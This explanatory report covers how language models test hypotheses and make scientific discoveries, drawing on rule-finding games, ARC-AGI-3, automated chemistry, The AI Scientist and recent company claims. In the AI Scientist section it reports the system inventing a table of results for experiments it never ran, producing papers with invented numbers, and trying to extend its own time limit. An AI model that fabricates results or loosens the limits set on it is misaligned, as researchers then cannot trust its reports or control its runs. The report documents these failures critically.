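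A second set of claims suggests why. All of them were feasible, so a model could score 100% by always answering "feasible". On this set, descriptions of experiments raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 79% to 98%, and the Gemini and Grok models also improved. GPT-5.1, whose accuracy the descriptions had not lowered on the first set, stayed at 84%. The simplest explanation is that reading about an experiment, even without its results, made most of the models more likely to accept the claim.

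## Can the models choose tests that could prove them wrong?

In a number game that psychologists use to study how people test their ideas, GPT-4o found the hidden rule 11% of the time, and its tests don't seem to have helped it do so. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could work out the rules of unfamiliar computer games, usually in fewer moves than a typical person. Reasoning models are much better than GPT-4-era models at finding hidden rules, but it isn't clear that they look any harder for evidence against their own guesses.

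### The 2-4-6 task

In 1960 Peter Wason asked people to work out a hidden rule, which was any three numbers in increasing order. He told them that 2, 4, 6 fit the rule. They then proposed other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each one fit. They could announce a rule at any time, and if it was wrong, they could continue until they gave up or 45 minutes had passed.

Someone who guesses "numbers rising by 2" might test 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Every such test will get a "yes", because any three numbers that rise by 2 are also in increasing order. To discover the mistake, they need to test three numbers that break their guess, such as 1, 2, 3.

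*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises Wason's results. Of 29 participants, six were right on their first announcement and 21 found the rule eventually. Those who were right first time ran 1.79 tests that conflicted with their current guess (incompatible tests) for every test that fit it (compatible tests), while the others ran 0.24.

### How much a test can tell

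Expected information gain is the amount by which a test should reduce our uncertainty, calculated before we know the result. For a test x with possible answers y, it is

G(x) = H(F) − Σ P(y | x) H(F | x, y),

where F is the unknown rule and H is uncertainty in bits. If N rules are equally likely, H is log₂ N.

Suppose only four rules are possible, all equally likely and all consistent with 2, 4, 6. We start with log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty.

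| Test | Ascending | All even | Rising by 2 | All positive | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 3, 5, 7 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 0.81 |
| 6, 4, 2 | No | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| 5, 3, −1 | No | No | No | No | 0 |

The test 8, 10, 12 is useless because the answer is certain to be yes. The test 3, 5, 7 has a three-quarters chance of a yes, which leaves three rules (1.58 bits of uncertainty), and a one-quarter chance of a no, which leaves only "all even" (0 bits). The expected remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the information gain is 0.81 bits. The test 6, 4, 2 leaves two rules whatever the answer, so the gain is exactly 1 bit. Testing 1, 2, 3 next always identifies the rule.

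The test 3, 5, 7 fits the guess "rising by 2" but could still refute it, since the answer would be no if the rule were "all even". Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that testing cases that fit one's guess is therefore not necessarily confirmation bias. Such a test can refute the guess whenever the true rule excludes some cases that the guess allows, but not in Wason's original task, where the true rule is broader than the usual guesses.

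Conversely, 5, 3, −1 doesn't fit the guess "rising by 2", but testing it wouldn't help us choose between the four rules, because it fits none of them. Wason's ratio is therefore only a rough measure of how well someone chooses tests.

### The game with language models

Jhaveri and colleagues gave language models a larger version of the task. They used 16 hidden rules in groups of four, and every starting example fit all four rules in its group. One example was −9, 55, −71, which fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". Each model played 80 games of 45 tests and had to state its current guess before every test. A game counted as a success if any guess was right, even if the model later abandoned it.

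The study's count of eleven models includes three Qwen3 models twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. The table shows some of the results. The last two columns give success rates with special prompts.

| Model | Reasoning | Found the rule (%) | Incompatible tests per compatible test | "Opposites" prompt (%) | Two-rule prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 11 | 0.25 | 16 | 14 |
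| Qwen3-8B | Off | 6 | 0.35 | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 21 | 0.15 | 36 | 40 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 33 | 0.50 | 36 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 41 | 0.14 | 61 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 73 | 0.66 | 78 | 78 |

GPT-4o's successes took an average of 0.00 turns, so it found the rule only when its first guess was right. When that guess was wrong, it never found the rule, even after 45 tests. Each starting example appeared four times, each time with a different hidden rule, so a solver that always made the same first guess for a given example and never revised it could score at most 25%.

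GPT-4o's ratio of 0.25 is close to the 0.24 for people who were wrong at first, but the comparison is loose because people chose when to announce a guess. All the models ran more compatible tests than incompatible ones.

Turning on reasoning raised the success rate of all three Qwen3 models but lowered their ratio of incompatible to compatible tests. The share of Qwen3-32B's tests that didn't fit its current guess fell from about a third to about one in eight. The model may have drawn better conclusions from each answer, or it may have chosen more informative compatible tests, such as 3, 5, 7. The ratio can't distinguish these explanations, but knowing the information gain of each test would help.

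Among models of the same type, those with a higher ratio also tended to find the rule more often. This doesn't prove that seeking contrary evidence caused their success, because failure could also lower the ratio. A model stuck on a wrong guess can keep confirming it for up to 45 turns, whereas the count stops when a model finds the rule.

The special prompts provide better evidence, because they change the behaviour of the same model. Both come from research on people:

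- **Think in opposites.** The model picks a feature of the previous example and tries three numbers that are opposite in that respect. If the example is ascending, for instance, it might try a descending one.
- **Two rules.** The model has to find one rule for "DAX" triples and another for "MED" triples, which are simply all those that don't fit the first rule. It hears "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". An example outside the guessed rule then helps with the second goal, and no longer looks like a failed attempt.

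The six reasoning models found the rule in 42% of games on average with the ordinary prompt, 55% with the first special prompt and 57% with the second. Most of them also ran a larger share of incompatible tests with the special prompts. The five models without reasoning improved from 19% to 25% with the first special prompt but fell to 13% with the second. Most reasoning models wrote more with the special prompts, which could explain part of their improvement. But QwQ-32B wrote less with the "opposites" prompt and still improved from 50% to 59%.

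Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models to behave this way without a special prompt, using tests proposed under the "opposites" prompt as examples. The effect seems to extend beyond number games. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B competition maths problems, told it when an answer was wrong, and let it try again up to five times. The original model solved 33% of the problems in one set, and the trained version solved 60%. Qwen3-32B gained much less, and its improvement could be due to chance.

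### Which objects switch on the machine?

The blicket task, from developmental psychology, tests whether a solver can discover causes. Some of the objects on a table are "blickets", which look no different from the rest but can switch on a machine. Under an OR rule, any one blicket switches it on, while under an AND rule, all the blickets must be on the machine together. The solver tries different combinations, then says which objects are blickets and, in some versions, which rule applies.

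If at least one of four objects is a blicket, there are 15 possible sets of blickets. With two possible rules, that makes 30 hypotheses. Suppose they are equally likely. Putting all four objects on the machine is as useless as testing 8, 10, 12, because the machine will switch on under every hypothesis. Testing one object gives an expected 0.88 bits of information. Testing two together gives exactly 1 bit, because the machine will switch on under half of the hypotheses.

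*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested models including GPT-4o on a text version of this task. The models did worse with eight objects than with four, and with AND rules than with OR rules. A simple program that always chose the action with the highest expected information gain found the answer every time. It took about as many actions with AND rules as with OR rules, so the AND rules were not inherently harder to investigate.

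GPT-4o narrowed down the hypotheses faster than the other language models, but less efficiently than the program. DeepSeek's reasoning model sometimes did worse than an agent that acted at random.

GX-Chen and colleagues separated the choice of tests from the interpretation of results by giving the models the program's observations, which ruled out every hypothesis but one. With AND rules, all the models did better than they had with observations collected by GPT-4o, so poor tests were part of the problem. But only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score, even though it was bad at collecting such evidence itself.

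GPT-4o still did worse on AND rules than on OR rules when it had the program's observations. This is clearer evidence of a bias than a preference for OR early in the game, because a biased model keeps favouring OR after the evidence has ruled it out. An early preference can be reasonable. For example, if two of four objects switch on the machine in the first test, 12 of the 15 remaining hypotheses involve an OR rule.

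Adults have a similar bias when they only watch the evidence, while four-year-olds are more willing to accept an AND rule. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), adults did better when they could choose their own tests. With AND rules, 69% of adults who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's. The table shows how often adults and models that chose their own tests got both the objects and the rule right.

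| Solver | AND rule (%) | OR rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 92 | 100 |
| GPT-5 mini | 63 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 | 79 |
| DeepSeek, reasoning model | 33 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 75 |
| DeepSeek, ordinary model | 4 | 46 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult, although it had only 24 trials per rule (six arrangements, each repeated four times). When it solved an AND problem, it took 10.4 tests on average, compared with 11.2 for successful adults and about five for an ideal solver. The best adults averaged 8.5 tests on the AND problems they solved. DeepSeek's reasoning model averaged 8.0 and o4-mini 7.5, though these two models solved only a third of the problems or fewer. Samiei and colleagues conclude that models often explore less efficiently than the best people, which, judging by the number of tests, is true of GPT-5 but not of every model. They also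 compare the models' accuracy with that of "top" humans, but they define these as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them.

Reasoning does not always help. In Jhaveri and colleagues' version of the blicket task, which also included a third type of rule, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in 78% of games without reasoning, while a version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning succeeded in 41%. Qwen3-32B succeeded in 64% with reasoning off and 57% with it on, though the "opposites" prompt raised its score with reasoning on to 86%.

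GX-Chen and colleagues found another remedy. They had the model list many different hypotheses before it started, treated them all as equally likely, and told it to choose actions that would eliminate as many as possible. With enough hypotheses on the list, the model did as well on AND rules as on OR rules. This suggests that GPT-4-era models could often use contrary evidence if the alternatives were listed first.

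### A simulated laboratory

The blicket task specifies what the solver can test and how. *DISCOVERYWORLD* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024) is a simulated world where an agent has to work this out for itself. It contains 120 tasks on eight topics, such as dating ancient objects, finding out why colonists are falling ill, and learning an unfamiliar language. The agent moves around a small map, picks up objects and uses instruments.

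In one task, the agent has to tune crystals so that they activate a reactor. It has several instruments and must discover that a crystal's frequency depends on its density. In one version, the frequency is 96 times the density reading plus 102. The agent has to find this formula by measuring some crystals with known frequencies, then use it to set the others.

Jansen and colleagues tested three agents, all based on GPT-4o. ReAct writes a thought before each action. Plan+Execute makes a plan one step at a time and carries out each step separately. Hypothesizer keeps a list of its current hypotheses and measurements and updates it after every action. Eleven scientists with at least a master's degree did one version of each of the harder tasks. The table lists completing a task separately from discovering the explanation behind it.

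| Measure | ReAct (%) | Plan+Execute (%) | Hypothesizer (%) | Scientists (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal tasks completed | 18 | 18 | 23 | 76 |
| Explanations found, normal tasks | 14 | 2 | 19 | 65 |
| Challenge tasks completed | 18 | 15 | 8 | 56 |
| Explanations found, challenge tasks | 10 | 1 | 8 | 44 |

Completing a task is weak evidence that a model discovered the rule behind it. On tasks about the nutrients plants need, ReAct completed 60% of the normal versions and 40% of the challenge versions without stating the right rule. People sometimes did the same. For example, some who couldn't find the formula for the crystals tried every possible frequency.

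The agents also struggled with tasks that have little to do with science. In separate tests of basic skills, ReAct got through a series of doors only 20% of the time, and the other two agents never did. Jansen and colleagues had partly allowed for this by letting agents jump directly to important places and to objects they had already seen. All three agents conversed perfectly with another character, and Hypothesizer always managed to measure an object with an instrument.

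The low scores therefore reflect several weaknesses, but poor navigation can't explain all of them. None of the agents completed a reactor task, although they carried out about 40 to 50% of the relevant steps, such as measuring the crystals. These results date from June 2024, before the first reasoning models, so they show little about what current agents can do.

Even this laboratory may be unrealistically simple. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *CausalGame* that earlier benchmarks for AI scientists do not explicitly include selection bias, measurement error or hidden causes. When measurements are unreliable, a single contrary result no longer refutes a hypothesis. If the answer to a yes-or-no test is wrong one time in ten, a test that would have given 1 bit of information gives only about 0.53. An experimenter then has to decide when to repeat a test and when to run a new one.

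### Questions from real research

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) bases its benchmark, the Scientific Discovery Evaluation, on real research projects instead of a simulated world. Experts in four fields divided their projects into common situations, such as planning how to make a molecule, and wrote or selected 1,125 questions about them.

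The best scores were 71% in biology, 60% in chemistry, 75% in materials science and 60% in physics. GPT-5, which had the top score in materials science and physics, reached 86% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult general science questions. Experts effectively can't answer some of the new questions without tools, so a score of 60% isn't necessarily worse than a scientist's.

Averages also hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5 scored 85% on planning how to make a molecule but only 23% on working out a molecule's structure from its nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, a common laboratory measurement. If a chemist relied on it for a whole project, one weak step might ruin the rest.

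The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generally did better than DeepSeek-V3.1, which Song and colleagues treat as its counterpart without reasoning. On a standard rule of thumb for whether a molecule could work as a drug taken by mouth, R1 scored 100% and V3.1 scored 65%. But increasing GPT-5's reasoning effort from medium to high made little difference in most fields, and the biggest gain, in chemistry, was from 53% to 60%. The top models from different companies also tended to choose the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, so taking a vote among them would not help much.

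These questions mostly test whether a model can interpret evidence, because someone else has already chosen what to measure. In another part of the study, models proposed hypotheses, received results from simulations or experiments, and revised their ideas. The best model varied from project to project, and models sometimes did well on a project despite low scores on the related questions. One likely reason is that models can use feedback to correct bad guesses during a project, but not when answering a question.

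### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests exploration directly. It replaces the static grids of earlier versions with games in which the player has to find out what each action does, work out the goal, and then reach it. A player who suspects that touching a coloured square opens a door has to use an action to test that.

The ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so a model scores lower if it repeats tests whose results are obvious. People can solve all the games, but a typical person scores well below 100%, as on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

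The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and the best reached about 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that used features from OpenAI. The two scaffolds differ mainly in what the model can remember.

OpenAI had found in July that the official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and ideas behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When the record of moves and notes passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also began deleting the oldest part, which removed some of the model's evidence.

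OpenAI changed both settings. With *retained reasoning*, the model can still read its earlier reasoning when it chooses the next action. With *context compaction*, the software summarises a conversation that has grown too long and keeps the main findings. On the public games, these changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra show the same pattern.

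| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold (%) | Cost | OpenAI's features (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6 | $48,090 | 98.4 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8 | $40,705 | 99.9 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | $37,317 | 98.4 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | $26,098 | 98.6 | $17,332 |

With the standard scaffold, Astra needed high reasoning effort to do well. When it could keep its earlier reasoning, the level of effort hardly mattered. More reasoning before each action seems to have partly made up for the loss of earlier reasoning. Higher effort also cost less, because Astra finished the games in fewer actions.

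ARC Prize originally excluded special scaffolds because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who had built software for a particular game. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made scaffold and 0% on an unfamiliar one. But retained reasoning and compaction are general features that contain no information about the games, so the 99.9% is a fair measure of what Astra can do in ordinary use. The 62.7% is better for comparing it with models from other companies.

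ARC Prize also reports that Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and invented a shorthand to track what was happening. This is strong evidence that it can learn efficiently from experiments. But action counts don't measure how often Astra tried to refute its own ideas, since a player who guesses the right rule at once needs few tests.

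GPT-6.2 Astra later scored slightly higher with the two scaffolds, at 70.3% and 100%. Faisal reports that the research team Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using an open-source system that can run offline.

Some developers have built the search for contrary evidence into the scaffold. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes an agent called Retrodict, which has to check that a proposed rule explains all its past observations before it can take another action. This lets the agent reject bad rules without taking an action, so it can save its actions for questions it can't answer from those observations. Another agent, Tycho, can have a helper write a program that simulates the game and try to prove the program wrong before using it to plan. Tycho's developers report a score of 100% at a cost of $2,986, but this was on the public games, which they could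 study in advance.

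## What have the models discovered when they ran experiments themselves?

In 2023, GPT-4 planned two chemical reactions that a robot then carried out, but chemists had known both reactions for decades. By late 2026, systems that used language models had produced a small new finding about yeast, a disputed one about an enzyme, and hundreds of claimed solutions to open questions in mathematics. People still chose most of the questions or set the limits of the search.

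### Chemistry with GPT-4

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, an agent that let GPT-4 run laboratory equipment. GPT-4 could search the web and the equipment's documentation, run calculations, and send instructions for an experiment.

In the main test, the researchers gave Coscientist a plate of chemicals and asked it to carry out two standard reactions, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings, which join pieces of molecules together.

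1. Coscientist searched the web for the usual conditions. About half of the time it ended up on Wikipedia.
2. It picked suitable chemicals for each reaction and calculated the volumes.
3. It wrote a program for a robot that moves liquids between plates.
4. The program used a wrong command for the device that heats and shakes the plate, so Coscientist read the documentation and corrected it.
5. The robot ran the program. People moved the plates by hand but made no decisions.

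Chemical analysis found the intended product of each reaction, though the reactions were standard textbook chemistry. The heating device was released after OpenAI had collected GPT-4's training data, so GPT-4 must have got the right command from the documentation.

Coscientist also had some trouble with simpler jobs. It could work out which wells of a plate held red, yellow and blue liquid from light absorption measurements only after a prompt to think about how colours absorb light. In a remote laboratory, its code ran correctly, but the experiment was still flawed because the equipment injected an air bubble along with the sample.

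*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes ChemCrow, a system that gave GPT-4 access to 18 tools, including programs that plan how to make a molecule. ChemCrow used an IBM robot to make an insect repellent and three catalysts, all known compounds. When the robot's software rejected a procedure, for instance because it used too little solvent, ChemCrow revised the procedure until the software accepted it. Bran and colleagues say that a chemist with the same tools could probably have got the same results.

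ChemCrow contributed to one new molecule. The researchers asked it to train a small statistical model on data about light-absorbing molecules and to suggest one that absorbs most strongly at a wavelength of 369 nanometres. The molecule turned out to absorb most strongly at 336 nanometres. That is fairly close, but we can't tell how much better it was than a random choice without knowing how widely the candidates varied.

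The study also showed a risk in letting models check such work. Four chemists generally preferred ChemCrow's answers to those of GPT-4 without tools, mainly because the chemistry was more accurate. GPT-4, when used as the grader, rated the answers without tools higher, which were more fluent but often wrong.

Coscientist and ChemCrow showed that GPT-4 could connect existing tools and recover from some errors, but neither result is much evidence about whether it can make discoveries. *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models* similarly describes most later catalyst studies that use language models as still being demonstrations on narrow tasks with a lot of human supervision.

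### The AI Scientist

Machine-learning research needs no laboratory, so a program can in principle do all of it. The Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners tried this in 2024 with a system that Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, describe. People supplied a research area, one or two example ideas and a small working program to start from. A GPT-4-era model then did the rest:

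1. It proposed about 50 ideas and searched a database of papers to discard any that weren't new.
2. For each remaining idea, it changed the program and ran up to five rounds of experiments. If the code failed, it had up to four more attempts to fix it.
3. It wrote a paper from its notes and graphs, section by section, and searched for work to cite.
4. A separate reviewer, based on GPT-4o, scored the paper.

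Lu and colleagues ran the system in three areas of machine learning, and the table combines the results from all three. The cost per paper is the total cost divided by the number of finished papers.

| Model | Ideas | Judged new by the model | Experiments completed | Papers finished | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 154 | 146 | 83 | 83 | about $9 |
| GPT-4o | 154 | 136 | 69 | 45 | about $20 |
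| DeepSeek Coder | 154 | 125 | 93 | 90 | about $0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 154 | 108 | 72 | 72 | about $5 |

The developers report a cost of $10 to $15 per paper. That is very cheap, but the papers weren't very good. No model averaged above 4.05 from the automated reviewer in any area, while a paper accepted at NeurIPS, a leading conference, usually scores about 6.

Lu and colleagues described errors in the system's papers. One paper reported a "3.3% improvement" when the measure, for which lower is better, had risen from 0.090 to 0.093. It also named the wrong type of processor, though the system had no way of knowing which type was used. An early version of the system invented a whole table of results after it was asked for experiments it hadn't run. Some ideas for language models seemed to work only because the program gave the model access to the text it was supposed to predict. When experiments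 took too long, the system sometimes tried to extend its time limit instead of speeding them up. Lu and colleagues advised readers to treat the papers as hints and not take the results at face value.

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested the system independently, using GPT-4o. They asked it for ways to make recommendation software use less energy. The system judged all 12 ideas to be new, including the two examples they had given it and several well-known techniques. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The system did no better in its developers' own tests with GPT-4o, completing experiments for only about half of the ideas it judged new.

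The experiments that did run were a bigger problem because some of their conclusions were wrong. One was supposed to compare four settings of a software-testing method, but it used the same setting every time. It also never reran the standard method it was reported to beat. Four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers. Beel and colleagues compared the work to that of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline.

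Each of the seven papers cost $6 and took about 3.5 hours of human work. Most of that time went into writing the starting program, which the system needs in a particular format. The evaluation used one topic, one small dataset and a model that Lu and colleagues had already found weaker than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it may understate what the system could do.

### What passed peer review

The second version of Sakana's system no longer needed a starting program written by people. The company reported its results in *Nature* in March 2026. According to The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*, the system produced a paper that passed the first round of peer review for a top AI conference, which almost a third of the human-written papers failed to do.

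Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that Sakana submitted three papers to a workshop, a smaller meeting attached to a conference, at ICLR 2025. The reviewers did not know who had written each paper. Only one of the three scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

One success in three attempts is weak evidence of reliability. If each paper had only a one-in-five chance of passing peer review, at least one of three would pass 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). Peer review is also noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Kirgis and colleagues add that developers can generate many papers cheaply and report only the successes.

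Another company, Intology, reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at the main ACL conference in 2025, which has a higher standard for acceptance than a workshop. However, people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

### A new result about yeast

Closed-loop experiments, in which each result helps determine the next test, don't require a language model. Long before GPT-4, a robot called Adam identified which genes in yeast produce certain enzymes. *Automating the practice of science* calls Adam the first fully automated machine to discover new scientific knowledge.

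Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have since added a language model to a system of this kind. The Brighter Side's *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* reports that the researchers did not trust the model to form the hypotheses, because language models can be inconsistent and make unsupported claims. They instead used inductive logic programming, which searches data for explicit rules. It produced 735 sets of rules from about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast. The researchers combined these rules with measurements of the chemicals in yeast cells to get 1,933 hypotheses.

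The language model then helped design experiments the laboratory could carry out and translated them into instructions for the machines. Robots grew the yeast and took samples, while people moved plates between machines and restocked supplies.

Several predictions failed. The system predicted that the amino acid arginine would protect yeast from lithium, but it didn't. It also predicted that glutamate would protect yeast from formic acid, but the results didn't support the proposed explanation. The researchers fed the new measurements back into the system, and a statistical model identified other substances that might explain resistance. One was aminoadipate, which yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine.

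The system found that yeast exposed to formic acid grew about 7% better for each extra millimole per litre of aminoadipate. The Chalmers team says this is the first demonstration of the effect. The discovery is modest, but the system made it by using a failed prediction to find a better one.

It is weaker evidence about language models because logic programs formed the original hypotheses and a statistical model suggested aminoadipate. The language model mainly turned hypotheses into workable experiments, much as Coscientist had done with known reactions.

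### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents much more freedom. They asked an agent to answer the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were still unpublished, so it could not look up the answers. Researchers who had written the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, graded the results.

One question was how to describe and control the personalities that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to the web and powerful processors.

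The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, rented processors, fixed crashes, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the study, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The only technical obstacle that needed human help was a fault in the scaffold.

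The graders nevertheless rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. They found the experiments poorly chosen, the writing very hard to follow and the conclusions unsupported. One agent tried six ways of using a model's internal activity to detect a change in the data. When all six failed, it concluded that internal activity offered no advantage, but six failures can't establish that because another method might work.

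The agents also stopped exploring too early. One had planned about 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although the instructions encouraged them to use it. Their papers exceeded the conference's length limit and would have been rejected without review for that alone.

The agents did some useful work. Their first ideas resembled those of the original authors, and one agent found that training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not make it behave badly more generally. The graders considered a few such minor findings interesting.

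Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had done the work, and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the agents' own automated reviews included many of the same objections, and grader bias can't explain a paper exceeding the page limit. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold had similar problems. These models were behind the best by late 2026, so the newest ones might do better.

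### The disputed enzyme

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced a new molecular biology laboratory and the laboratory's first discovery. Claude agents propose hypotheses there, and human scientists test them. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, a Japanese version of its article "When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?", reports that a system of 950 agents took 21 hours to find a repeating pattern of DNA around a known enzyme. Anthropic said that nobody had described this pattern before.

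The announcement compared the pattern to the one that led to the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the discovery a potential successor to CRISPR, according to The Economist. Some biologists objected strongly. One wrote in a widely shared post that finding strange genes beside repeated sequences is often the easy part. Researchers then have to find out what the enzyme does and whether they can make it do something useful.

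The finding may not have been new either. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (New York Times, 2026) reports that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right about the four years, people found the system first, though Claude may still have found it independently. Sharing the findings with a chatbot doesn't prove that Anthropic's agents had access to them, but it makes the agents' independence harder to establish.

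The agents may have saved biologists a lot of searching, which would be valuable even if the comparison with CRISPR turns out to be wrong.

### 722 mathematics manuscripts

OpenAI made a much larger claim two weeks later, on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Economist counts solutions to more than 300 open questions in them.

Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The writer states every definition and step as code, and a small program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the ones before. This is a much stricter check than most human reviewers can manage. A mathematician still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original question, but that statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

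The other manuscripts did not have this protection. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof could contain errors. The 722 is therefore the number of manuscripts, and fewer results had been verified at the time of release. A valid proof can also be of little interest, and Lean can't check for that.

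Even so, a correct solution to an open question is new knowledge, however the model found it. It is much stronger evidence of discovery than a paper that a few reviewers found acceptable.

### Who did what

The table compares the division of work in each project.

| Project | Who chose the question | Who designed the test | Who carried it out | Who checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coscientist | Researchers | GPT-4 | Robot, with people moving plates | Researchers, by chemical analysis |
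| ChemCrow's four syntheses | Researchers | GPT-4 and chemistry software | Robot | Researchers |
| The AI Scientist (2024) | People chose the area, the model chose the idea | The model | Computer | GPT-4o, then researchers |
| Chalmers yeast study | People set the scope, logic programs formed the hypotheses | Language model, within set limits | Robots, with people moving plates | Researchers, from automated measurements |
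| Kirgis and colleagues' study | Authors of the unpublished papers | Claude Opus 4.8 | Computer | The same authors |
| Anthropic's enzyme | Anthropic set the field, agents formed the hypotheses | Agents for the search, people for the laboratory tests | Agents searched, people ran the tests | Anthropic's scientists |
| OpenAI's mathematics | Existing open questions | No experiment needed | The model wrote the proofs | Lean for many, incomplete for the rest |

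*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes automating research from making a genuine conceptual discovery. The AI Scientist clearly automated research, since it went from an idea to a formatted paper with little help, but a program can complete every stage of a project without producing a true finding.

### Why proofs come faster than experiments

In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and four colleagues (2026) contrast fields by how easily answers can be checked. In mathematics and the search for better programs, a computer can check a candidate almost for free, often as soon as a model produces it. Systems that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved on results that had stood for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only partial information.

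Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's proposals is right, and each proposal costs $1 to generate. If c is the cost of a perfect test, the expected cost of finding a correct proposal is

(1 + c) × 1,000.

This comes to $1,010 with a proof checker that costs one cent per proposal, and $501,000 with a laboratory test that costs $500. The model is equally good at generating ideas in both cases, but a research group could afford to test far fewer of them in the laboratory. Time also limits testing, since a computer may check a proof in seconds, while an experiment on yeast has to wait for the yeast to grow.

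Real experiments also give wrong answers. Suppose a test detects 80% of correct hypotheses but also gives a positive result for 5% of wrong ones. If one of 1,000 proposals is correct, the test will produce on average about 50 false positives and 0.8 true ones, so a proposal that tests positive has less than a 2% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, that chance rises to about 20% after a second positive result and about 80% after a third. Repetition helps much less if the errors have a common cause, such as a contaminated sample.

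A model that proposes better hypotheses would need fewer tests. Researchers can also avoid unnecessary tests by keeping good records. The Chalmers system proposed that the amino acid proline protects yeast from formic acid, but it gave the experiment a lower priority because its database already contained measurements that contradicted this.

Easy checking also helps with training. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt, and a proof checker can supply millions. The Economist mentions speculation that OpenAI's manuscripts were a by-product of such training. A laboratory that completes a few hundred experiments a year could supply far fewer rewards.

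Machine learning lies somewhere in between. Computers can run the experiments, and they can also check the result if the goal is a single number, such as the speed of training a small model. Kirgis and colleagues cite several projects in which agents beat human experts at tasks like this. But the check still has to measure the right thing. Some of The AI Scientist's language models could see the text they were supposed to predict, which raised their scores without making them better at prediction.

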